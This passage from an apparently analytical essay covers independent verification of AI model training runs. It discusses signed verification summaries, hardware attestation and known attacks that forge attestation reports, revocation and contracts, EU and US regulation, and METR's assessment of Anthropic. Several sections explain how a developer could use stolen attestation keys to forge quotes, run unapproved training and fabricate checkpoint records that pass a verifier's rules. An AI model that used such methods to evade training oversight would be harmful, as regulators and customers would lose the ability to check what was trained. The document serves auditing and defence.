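In the main tests, the program checked 1% of steps. These checks alone would have a 95% chance of exposing D if it falsified 300 steps, but only a 1% chance if it falsified one. The fingerprints help protect against someone swapping the weights between steps, because a change has to alter many weights at once to escape them.

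Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In the main performance tests, on two GPUs, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system almost always detected undeclared training data in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. D's run used 1,024 GPUs, so these results are weak evidence of the overhead it would face.

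The hospital would have to receive the following to check D's run:

- the initial weights and optimizer state
- the final weights
- the complete tape
- a digest of the training function, which is the code that performs one step

It wouldn't need the training data or the code. The initial weights reveal little if D started from random numbers, but they reveal the whole base model if D fine-tuned one. The tape also contains hashes of short stretches of the training text, so a competitor could test whether D had used a particular document. Someone still has to review the training function's code.

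The weakest point for D's customers is probably the recording program, which runs on D's machines. In the fast version, obfuscation is meant to stop D from altering the program or extracting its keys. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and D would have months to defeat it. Their security proofs allow for a different version, in which a zero-knowledge proof shows that the program ran correctly, but the reported overheads are for the obfuscated version. D could instead run the program in a TEE, but that would again require trusting a chip maker.

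### What each method costs and removes

For D's model, the hospital could start with a capped list of verifiers, a public log and sealed evidence. These are cheap, need no new cryptography and address different failures. An attested verifier is worth adding if D mainly worries that Northgate might leak its secrets. A second verifier makes more sense if the hospital doubts Northgate's competence. Zero-knowledge proofs are still too slow to cover D's entire training run, but a proof about the signed hardware evidence would be a much smaller task.

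| Method | Main cost | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capped list | Keeping the list up to date | A verifier's power outside its field | Errors within that field |
| Attested verifier | Publishing and reviewing the verifier's code | Staff's ability to read evidence or change a verdict | Chip makers, bugs and human judgement |
| Public log | Running and watching the log, and less privacy for D | Secret and contradictory summaries | False statements told to everyone |
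| Several verifiers | More fees, and secrets in more hands | Dependence on one firm | Shared data, software and chips |
| Sealed evidence | Storing the archive and paying for spot checks | The chance to swap evidence later | Missing evidence and rare bad records |
| Zero-knowledge proof of compliance | Developing and producing the proof | Trust in the verifier's mechanical checks | Chip makers and code review |
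| Zero-knowledge proof of training | About 1,000 times the computing time for fine-tuning | Trust in the verifier and the chip makers for the computation | Whether the data was lawful and accurate |
| Training Witnesses | Up to 19% more training time in tests | The need to repeat the whole run | The recording program and code review |

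## What happens when a hardware flaw is found after signing

Nearly all of these methods still depend on chips that report their state correctly, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers showed how to forge such reports. If a flaw turns up in an ordinary server, the operator installs a fix and the relying party asks for a new report before sending more data. This doesn't work for a finished training run, because a report that D's machines produce in October describes their state in October, not during the run, and the fix doesn't make old reports reliable.

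Birkholz and colleagues call evidence fresh if it still reflects the attester's latest state. That test doesn't suit a VSA about training, because the weights don't change and the machines' current condition no longer matters. But the verifier's knowledge does go out of date. Northgate may sign a summary in February without knowing about a hardware flaw that is widely known by October.

### A verdict without an end date

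The VSA format has no expiry field, unlike the EAR, and its timestamp is optional. It also has no field for where recipients can check for a withdrawal. A summary that passes the seven checks in 2027 will still pass them in 2037, even if Northgate no longer stands by it.

The hospital could set a maximum age for the summary, such as 90 days, but it would then have to repeat the checks for as long as it uses the model. If its software checks the summary only when downloading the weights, an age limit won't protect the hospital from flaws discovered later.

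The hospital also needs a way to learn of withdrawals. It can stop accepting Northgate's key, level or policy, but it would then also reject summaries for models that the flaw doesn't affect.

### Forged reports from up-to-date machines

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extracted attestation keys from Intel servers that had the highest trust status, "UpToDate". With such a key, they could sign any report for TDX or for SGX, Intel's TEE for individual programs, without running anything in a TEE. The attack requires physical access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, the attack takes about 15 minutes, and one forged report verified at the highest trust level even though it contained nonsensical measurements.

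A related attack, Battering RAM, uses a device that cost its inventors less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of them work. SecurityWeek lists Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP as the affected technologies. A third attack, BadFuse, needs no physical access.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Affected products | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Secrets read from protected memory |
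| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Forged SGX and TDX reports; keys read from a protected virtual machine on AMD |
| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the host's software and firmware | AMD EPYC Milan processors | Forged SEV-SNP reports for any firmware version |

TEE.fail also undermined GPU attestation through the CPU, on which trust in the GPU depends, without breaking NVIDIA's chips. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it came from their own, and passed the check while running workloads without any TEE protection.

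*Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that binds the GPU's report to the CPU's quote by placing the report inside the quote. On an intact machine, this should make it harder to reuse a GPU report from another machine, but anyone who holds the CPU's attestation key can sign a quote containing any GPU report.

In D's run, only the CPU quotes connect the training image with the key that signs the checkpoint records, so a stolen CPU key would undermine those records as well as the quotes. D could use the stolen key to forge quotes, run a different program on its genuine GPUs and invent the checkpoint records, and the run would appear to meet all six of Northgate's rules.

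### How the chip makers replied

Intel and AMD both consider physical attacks out of scope for these products. Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th and 5th generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors as affected, and says the research doesn't change the company's position. SC Media reported that neither company intended to issue mitigations. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that no update can change the memory encryption in current processors. The weakness will therefore probably remain until the processors are replaced.

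Northgate signed the VSA for D's first model almost a year after the TEE.fail disclosure. Northgate's policy could still have accepted forged evidence, because the attack works on machines that count as fully up to date.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes BadFuse, an attack that extracted the secret from which a Milan processor derives its attestation keys. AMD responded differently to this attack, telling the researchers that no action was necessary because BadFuse first requires another attack, which exploits a vulnerability the company had already disclosed. AMD had listed that vulnerability in a 2021 bulletin without technical details, and nobody publicly showed how to exploit it until 2026. A verifier that appraised a run on Milan processors in 2024 could have read the bulletin without realising that the attestation reports might be worthless.

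### When the suspect owns the machines

Excluding physical attacks makes sense for a customer who rents a machine in a building that a cloud company guards, but that reasoning doesn't apply to D, which guards its own building.

The draft of SLSA's Build Environment track excludes both physical attacks and side channels (leaks through indirect signs such as timing). NVIDIA documents a deployment for AI labs with dedicated hosts, in which the lab's own host software and administrators remain trusted. This protects the lab from the infrastructure's owner, but it doesn't protect the lab's customers from the lab.

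Birkholz and colleagues, by contrast, say that in many cases a device's owner must not be able to extract its keys, because an owner who had the keys could forge evidence. A confidential training run in the developer's own data centre seems to be such a case, and the affected servers don't meet the requirement.

Northgate can make forgery more laborious by checking that the machines' identifiers all differ. The chip maker's certificates tie each attestation key to a particular processor, so D would then have to attack every machine it wants to misrepresent. At 15 minutes per machine, attacking all 128 would take only 32 hours, and D may not need to attack them all, since a single machine can be enough to manipulate the weights.

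It would help more to train on machines that somebody else guards, and to prove that the training ran there. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes that the organisation managing a machine sign a certificate for the processor's unique identifier. The verifier then compares this identifier with the one in the hardware evidence. This comparison took about five milliseconds in tests on Intel machines. Intel has proposed a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements.

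Neither scheme helps if D signs for machines in its own building. Sakurai excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's machines, so the signature would have to come from a cloud company or another party with no stake in D's model.

### A run in January and a flaw in October

Suppose D trains a second model on the same cluster from 1 to 31 January 2027. D again saves a checkpoint every three days, so Northgate receives 11 rounds of evidence, with 12,672 quotes and reports in total. Northgate signs a VSA on 15 February, and the hospital starts using the model in March.

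On 12 October, researchers disclose a new flaw in D's type of processor. It lets anyone who controls the host forge quotes, unless the processor has a December 2026 firmware update that Northgate's policy didn't require at the time. D can install the update on any remaining machines and prove that it has, but the hospital needs to know whether the update was in place in January.

| Question in October | Regulator with the raw evidence | Hospital with only the VSA | Northgate |
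|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines lacked the update? | Can look up the versions in the quotes | Can't tell | Can look them up if it kept the quotes |
| Does the run still meet the policy? | Can appraise the evidence again | Has to ask Northgate | Can appraise the evidence again if it kept it |
| Can it get new hardware evidence about January? | No | No | No |
| What can it do about the VSA? | Publish its own finding | Stop accepting it | Withdraw it or sign a new one |

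The hospital may not realise that the news concerns its model. The VSA contains no processor model or firmware version. Keeping these details secret protected D, but the hospital now can't judge its own risk without them.

Northgate is better off only if it kept the evidence. Its 1,408 EARs can't replace that evidence unless they include the quotes, because Northgate can't determine the firmware version from a `hardware` score of 2. If a contract required deletion after a year, Northgate would still have everything it needs in October 2027, but it wouldn't if the disclosure had come in March 2028. If D holds the only archive, sealed or not, Northgate has to ask D for records that might drive away D's customers.

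### What a second appraisal can settle

When Northgate appraises January's evidence in October, some certificates that were valid in January may have expired, which is no reason to fail the run. Northgate should judge expiry as of January but take account of every flaw known in October. To do this, it needs to archive January's certificates, reference values and revocation data along with the quotes.

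Suppose the quotes show that 112 of the 128 machines had the update. Northgate can still rely on the quotes from those machines if someone who breaks the old firmware can't forge quotes for the new version. AMD designed its attestation keys to prevent such forgery, but BadFuse defeats that protection on Milan processors. The quotes from the other 16 machines may well be genuine, but Northgate can no longer show it.

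| Kind of flaw | What a second appraisal can settle |
|---|---|
| A bug in Northgate's own software | Whether the run met the policy, since the evidence is sound |
| Forgery limited to old firmware | Which machines were safe from the flaw |
| Forgery for any firmware version, as with BadFuse | Only whether the processors are of an affected type |
| Forgery through physical access, as with TEE.fail | Nothing, if the processors are of an affected type |

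A quote signed with a key extracted through TEE.fail can pass every test a genuine one passes, so a second appraisal would return "affirming" again. Northgate would have to investigate who had access to the machines, and if the machines are in D's own building, D keeps the visitor logs and camera footage.

NVIDIA warns that on Hopper GPUs, a repair that switches off faulty memory channels also changes the measurements, and that older drivers then report an attestation failure. If Northgate compared a fresh report from such a GPU with an old one, a difference wouldn't prove that anyone had tampered with the GPU.

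Repeating part of the run could provide new information. Northgate could pick the checkpoint of 10 January, have the next three days of training repeated on machines outside D's control, and compare the resulting digest with that of 13 January. This would take about a tenth of the computing time of the original run. It would work only if D had kept the data and set up its GPUs to give exactly the same result each time, so D and Northgate would have to plan for it before training.

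### Limiting the damage

An age limit caps how long the hospital can rely on an outdated verdict. If summaries last 90 days and Northgate renews each one just before it expires, a flaw disclosed at a random moment takes 45 days on average to affect the hospital's decision. With a limit of 24 hours, the average falls to 12 hours, but Northgate has to renew each summary 365 times a year.

Northgate can't simply change the date, since `timeVerified` records an actual verification. It has to check each time whether new flaws affect the evidence. Someone has to pay for these checks as long as anyone uses the model. If Northgate goes out of business, even sound models lose their summaries.

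A status list would work faster. Northgate could publish a signed and dated list of withdrawn VSAs, which the hospital would download every day. Sakurai's system includes a similar list for machine certificates, so that an organisation can act without waiting for the chip maker, and checking it added less than a millisecond. But that list covers machines, so Northgate would still have to work out which VSAs depended on the listed machines.

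Since a VSA has no standard field for the list's address, Northgate and the hospital would have to agree on the address separately. The hospital also has to decide what to do when it can't get a current list. If it keeps using an old one, an attacker who blocks the download can keep a withdrawn summary in use. Northgate might be reluctant to add an entry, because D is a paying client and a withdrawal raises questions about the original appraisal. An "under review" status would let Northgate warn the hospital before reaching a conclusion.

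Reissuing a summary doesn't cancel the old one. If Northgate signs a FAILED summary in November, the PASSED summary from February still passes all seven checks, and D or a reseller can keep showing it. The hospital therefore also needs an age limit or a status list, and Northgate needs to keep the evidence for as long as customers use the model. With these measures, the hospital could deal with the October flaw fairly well, but they wouldn't reveal a physical attack that D carried out on its own machines. Protection against that has to be in place before training starts.

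## Whether customers and regulators can rely on a summary

A hospital reads a VSA to decide whether to buy and use one model. A regulator wants to know whether D has obeyed the law, and it can often demand evidence that customers can't get. To see how far each can rely on the summary, assume the main safeguards are in place: D trained on machines guarded by a cloud company, Northgate applied the precise version of its six rules, and the hospital checks a status list for withdrawn summaries.

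### Three questions from a customer

| Question | What the VSA establishes | What else the hospital needs |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the weights that came out of the attested run? | Yes, if the digest matches | For a hosted model, a promise to serve those weights |
| Did the run use the approved code and the listed data? | Yes, if Northgate appraised it correctly | A way to learn what is on the list |
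| Did D use any forbidden data? | Only that the run read no unlisted files | A warranty, an indemnity and audit rights |

A VSA is most useful for the first question, because the hospital can compute the digest of the files itself. But if the hospital's IT contractor compresses the weights to run on cheaper hardware, the compressed files have a different digest and the VSA no longer covers them. The hospital should therefore check the original files before compression and keep its own record of the conversion. If it uses the model through D's website, it has no files to check, so the contract should require D to serve the weights with the certified digest and to announce any change.

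The second question depends on what "approved" means. Northgate approved the training code, and the dataset digests in the checkpoint records match the list in D's provenance. The hospital therefore knows that D kept to the list, but this is useful only if the list was acceptable, and the hospital has never seen it. D could show the hospital the dataset names in confidence, or Northgate could add a rule about the datasets' contents, such as "no dataset contains patient records".

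Such a rule leads to the third question, which is the hardest because answering it requires proving a negative. Suppose the hospital forbids using patient records obtained without consent. One of D's suppliers delivers a file of 500 million documents, including 50,000 such records. D lists the file, the training program reads it, the digests match, and the run passes.

Northgate could compare the documents with digests of known forbidden records, but this finds only exact copies. It could also read a random sample. A sample of 10,000 documents has a 63% chance of including at least one of the forbidden records, but the reviewer would still have to recognise it, and the text of a medical record doesn't show whether the patient consented. The threat model in Atlas (Spoczynski et al.) includes producers who declare their dependencies inaccurately. Hardware-backed records can expose an undeclared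 file, but not a false description of a declared one.

### What the contract has to cover

SLSA offers some support for putting these matters into a contract. Among the options for customers of closed-source vendors, SLSA's maintainers list a contract term that requires the vendor to implement SLSA. For D's model, the hospital would want more specific terms:

- **A warranty** that the dataset list is complete and that D had the right to use everything on it.
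- **An indemnity**, under which D pays if a patient or a copyright holder sues the hospital over the training data.
- **An audit right**, so that an auditor of the hospital's choice can open records from the sealed archive and inspect the datasets.
- **A duty to notify** the hospital if Northgate withdraws the summary or puts it under review.

These terms and the VSA strengthen each other. A warranty is of little use if the hospital can't prove that D broke it, and the sealed archive gives the hospital's auditor evidence that D can't change unnoticed. The contract also covers what no measurement can show. But an indemnity helps only if D can afford to pay it, and money doesn't undo the harm if a model trained on bad data gives a patient the wrong advice.

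The hospital has a weaker claim against Northgate, because Northgate's contract is with D. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that a lender couldn't sue an audit firm for ordinary negligence over accounts the firm had certified for another client. Courts elsewhere have since taken different views, and the hospital shouldn't depend on how a court would apply them to a signed verification summary. It can ask Northgate for a reliance letter, in which Northgate accepts responsibility to the hospital up to an agreed amount. Northgate will probably charge for this, and a refusal would help the hospital judge how far to rely on the summary.

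### The comparison with SOC 2

Companies already rely on auditors whose working papers they never see. Before a hospital buys a cloud service, it often asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant examines the provider's controls against criteria published by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). The report always covers security, and the provider can choose to add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months.

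The auditor keeps the working papers, such as samples, screenshots and interview notes, but the customer still receives much more than a verdict, so this seems only a partial precedent for the VSA.

| | SOC 2 Type 2 report | D's VSA |
|---|---|---|
| Who can issue one | A licensed accountancy firm | Anyone with a signing key |
| Who sets the criteria | The profession | Northgate |
| What the reader sees | The opinion, a description of the system, and each control with its test and result | The verdict, the policy's identifier and a level |
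| Exceptions | Listed with the test results | In an extension field that software may ignore |
| Who may read it | Customers and others with enough knowledge, usually under a confidentiality agreement | Anyone |
| Subject | An organisation's controls over a period | Exact files |

The SOC 3 report is a closer match to a verification summary, because it is a short version for the general public that leaves out the individual tests and their results. Customers making a serious decision generally ask for the SOC 2 report, so their acceptance of SOC 2 doesn't show that they would accept a verdict without the supporting detail.

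Northgate could also write a long-form report on D's run, describing each test, how many records it covered and any exceptions found. D could give that report to buyers under a confidentiality agreement, and the VSA could include the report's digest in an extension field. The hospital's software would check the VSA automatically, and hospital staff would read the report once, before the purchase.

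Unlike a SOC 2 report, the VSA lets a customer check whether a particular downloaded file is the right one. A SOC 2 report might show that a company generally controls changes to its software well, so a hospital could reasonably ask for both, a SOC 2 report about D and a VSA about the model.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

A regulator might accept a VSA as fulfilling a legal duty, treat it as evidence supporting a developer's filing, or use it to decide whom to inspect. None of the laws below mentions VSAs.

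Suppose D sells its model in the EU and the model is versatile enough to count as a general-purpose AI model under the EU AI Act. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 training operations as one rough indicator of such a model, and D used 7.2 × 10^24.

Article 53 requires D to keep technical documentation of the model and give it to the authorities on request. The documentation has to describe the architecture, the training process, the origin of the data and the computing resources that D used. D's VSA is designed to leave out most of these details, so it can't replace the documentation. It could support the documentation by tying it to the run. If Northgate checked that the documented datasets and the checkpoint records agree, the authority would have some reason to believe a description that D wrote itself.

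Article 53 also entitles a company that builds D's model into its own AI system to documentation about the model's capabilities, limits and training data, subject to protection for trade secrets. A hospital that builds such a system might qualify, and D couldn't answer its request with a VSA. D also has to publish a summary of its training content, which is a prose description and, unlike a VSA, contains no verdict.

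**Article 55** adds duties for models with systemic risk. The law presumes this risk above 10^25 training operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. The developer has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its infrastructure. A VSA about training shows almost nothing about how a model behaves, so it could support only the duty to protect the model and its infrastructure. But a VSA for "below 10^25 operations" could help D show why it hadn't sent the Commission the notice required above that threshold.

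Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. If the Commission asks how many GPUs D used and D sends a VSA without that number, the answer is incomplete. The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for incomplete or misleading answers. D stays responsible even if its lawyers supply the answer, so it probably could not shift that responsibility onto Northgate.

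**Article 92** lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model and request access to it, including its source code, if the information isn't enough or if the Commission is investigating systemic risks. The Commission may appoint independent experts to help, so a firm like Northgate could take part in enforcement, but D would have no influence over which firm the Commission chose.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

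The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. An independent online guide of the same name lists 11 changes and reports that none rolled back rules already in force, which include the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Enforcement powers over models took effect on 2 August.

The amendments add powers over AI systems, meaning finished products rather than the models inside them. These powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for some sectors. If D offered a general chatbot based on its model, the AI Office could order D to explain the chatbot and keep all the documents needed to assess compliance. The Office could also appoint outside auditors and send its officials to inspect D's premises, copy records and question staff.

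The AI Office's new powers lapse five years after an infringement ends, so a developer that deletes the evidence behind a VSA after one year could be unable to defend itself for the next four. The Office's officials may enter only premises in the EU. If D's cluster is in Texas, they can't inspect it, so signed hardware evidence would be more valuable to them than to a regulator that could.

Under EU law, a third party called a "notified body" assesses whether certain high-risk systems meet the rules before they go on sale. A public authority must first designate that body, and under the amendments the Commission can immediately withdraw work it has delegated to a body that performs badly. Northgate is not a notified body. Companies can follow the act's codes of practice to demonstrate compliance, but according to the European Parliament and Council, even those codes don't create a legal presumption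 that a company complies. A private audit firm's custom level is unlikely to carry more weight.

### Duties in the United States

California's **SB 53**, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. D used about a fourteenth of that, so the law wouldn't apply to it. The heaviest duties apply to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. It must report critical safety incidents to the state.

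A VSA can't replace any of these, but it could support a statement that an outside verifier checked part of the training. SB 53 also sensibly lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, provided they describe the nature of the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. D's VSA has no equivalent, so readers can see that the evidence is absent but not what kinds of evidence there were.

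New York's **RAISE Act**, which was amended to bring it closer to California's law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with a 72-hour deadline for reports in New York. The state is setting up an office for the act in its Department of Financial Services. A VSA could play the same supporting role as in California.

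The federal government's rules for its own suppliers once came closest to accepting a summary. Under a 2022 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), agencies had to obtain a signed statement from software producers that they followed secure development practices, or an assessment by an approved third party in its place. OMB's memorandum M-26-05 rescinded that requirement in January 2026, and each agency now decides what assurance it needs based on risk. Agencies may still use the old form and ask for a list of the software's components. An agency could therefore accept a VSA or require one in a contract, but no government-wide rule requires suppliers to provide any attestation.

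| Rule | Could a VSA satisfy it? | Could it support a filing? | Could it help choose whom to inspect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 53 | No | Yes, by tying the documentation to the run | Yes |
| EU, Article 55 | No | Slightly, on security | Slightly |
| EU, Article 91 | Only if the Commission asks for the VSA itself | Yes, attached to a full answer | Yes |
| EU, Article 92 | No | Yes, as background for an evaluation | Yes |
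| California, SB 53 | No | Yes, on outside evaluators | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | No | Probably | Yes |
| US federal purchasing | If the agency accepts it | Yes | Yes |

The last column may be the most useful in practice. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 staff. They can't appraise 35,712 quotes and reports for every large training run, so the unit has to prioritize. It could start with developers that have no summary, or whose summary has exceptions or comes from a lenient verifier.

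If a PASSED summary reliably kept inspectors away, it would be most useful to a developer with something to hide, and that developer would look for the least demanding verifier. Inspectors should therefore also inspect a random sample of developers with perfect summaries.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic is a current example of outsiders relying on an assessor who saw more than they did. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. The staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

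METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so readers can check only part of the reasoning. In the published benchmark analysis, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of doing the analysis give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

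#### The case for relying on it

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company gives evaluators deep access instead of publishing the evidence. Some of the information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Without redactions, there might have been no assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report.

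The public also learned something it couldn't have worked out alone. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at released models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace of progress hasn't changed. Anthropic's unreleased models rule out that interpretation. A VSA can likewise let others benefit from an assessor's access. If 200 hospitals each wanted to examine D's evidence, D would have to trust 200 organisations with its secrets, and most of them would lack the staff to understand the evidence.

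#### The case against

Bot Mutiny reports that METR says the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. This is a particular problem because, according to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another team with the same access might have reached a different estimate, but outsiders can't check. Anthropic also controlled the scope to some extent. Midway through, before METR had reached a conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which readers know only because METR disclosed it.

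METR also disclosed two possible pressures on its judgement. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Readers can use these disclosures to decide whether to discount the findings, but a VSA has no field for similar disclosures.

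In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, argues more broadly that safety standards can't develop if people have to rely on opaque judgement. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could cleanly verify, so talk of "auditing" is premature. On this view, secrecy leaves a conclusion unverified and also prevents other researchers from examining the method and improving it.

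#### How far this applies to D

Cotra's objection is weaker for most of Northgate's six rules, because they concern questions with definite answers, such as whether a chip's signature is valid or a digest matches. Northgate can publish the rules and the program that applies them, so others can criticise the method while the evidence stays secret. The objection applies fully to the review of D's training code and to any rule about the content of the data. A hospital can reasonably rely on Northgate's summary for the rules with definite answers, given good safeguards, but should want the long-form report for the rest.

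METR's report also shows how much a verdict leaves out. Suppose a policy had required Anthropic's progress to be at least 1.5 times as fast as before. With a central estimate of about 2, the result might well have been PASSED. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3, and the summary wouldn't have included that. Verifiers should issue VSAs only for questions they can answer with yes or no, and use a report with ranges and reasons when the answer is uncertain.

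A further objection applies to regulators but not to customers, because a regulator acts for people who had no say in choosing the verifier. A hospital that trusts the wrong verifier mostly bears the loss from a bad purchase itself, though its patients may suffer too. If a regulator treats Northgate's verdict as final, a firm that D selected and paid has in effect decided whether D obeyed the law, and courts and legislators have no evidence with which to review that decision. So a regulator should be able to re-examine the evidence, even if it rarely does.

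### Different evidence for customers and authorities

These conflicting needs point to tiered access, in which everyone gets a verdict but only some can see what it rests on. For D's model, the tiers could look like this:

| Recipient | What it receives | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Any customer | The VSA | Check the files and the verdict automatically |
| A serious buyer, under a confidentiality agreement | Northgate's long-form report | Judge the tests and exceptions |
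| The hospital's auditor, in a dispute | Selected records from the sealed archive, and the datasets | Test whether D broke its warranty |
| The authority | The whole archive, the training code and the dataset list | Repeat the appraisal |

The tiers must refer to the same evidence, so Northgate should give the authority the sealed archive's Merkle root when it signs the VSA. If the authority also sends its own nonces during training, it doesn't have to rely on Northgate for the dates.

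Mowshowitz similarly proposes that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full report of METR's assessment and whatever else the company knows. The public would still see only the redacted version, but elected representatives could check whether the redactions hid anything that changes the conclusion.

D may worry that a government archive of many developers' secrets would be an attractive target for spies. The EU AI Act requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect trade secrets and delete the data once they no longer need it. An authority could reduce the risk further by examining the archive on D's premises, or by asking first for a random sample and requesting the rest only if it finds a problem.

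Customers benefit from the authority's access only if they learn the result. Suppose the authority repeats the appraisal and finds that 16 machines ran unapproved software. If it has to keep this secret, the hospital will continue to see a valid PASSED summary. The European Parliament and Council require the AI Office to publish its non-compliance decisions for the systems it supervises, including the companies' names and any penalties, while respecting confidential information. But these decisions come only after proceedings that may take many months. The authority could warn customers sooner if it were able to place an "under review" entry on Northgate's status list without giving its reasons.

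The top tier also needs an authority with the skill and the time to use it. If each examination took as much work as METR's did, the EU's 36 evaluators could carry out about 14 at a time, provided they did nothing else. Checking signed records is more mechanical than estimating the pace of research, so D's archive should take less effort to examine, but reviewing the code and data could still take weeks.

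In some places, that tier may be empty. D's model is too small to fall under the main duties in California and New York, and an American agency that doesn't buy the model has no general right to see how D trained it. A hospital in Ohio would then have only what D and Northgate chose to give it, unless it had negotiated an audit right. Such a customer has to rely on its contract for the scrutiny a regulator would provide elsewhere, and the time to ask for an audit right is before the purchase, while D still wants the sale.
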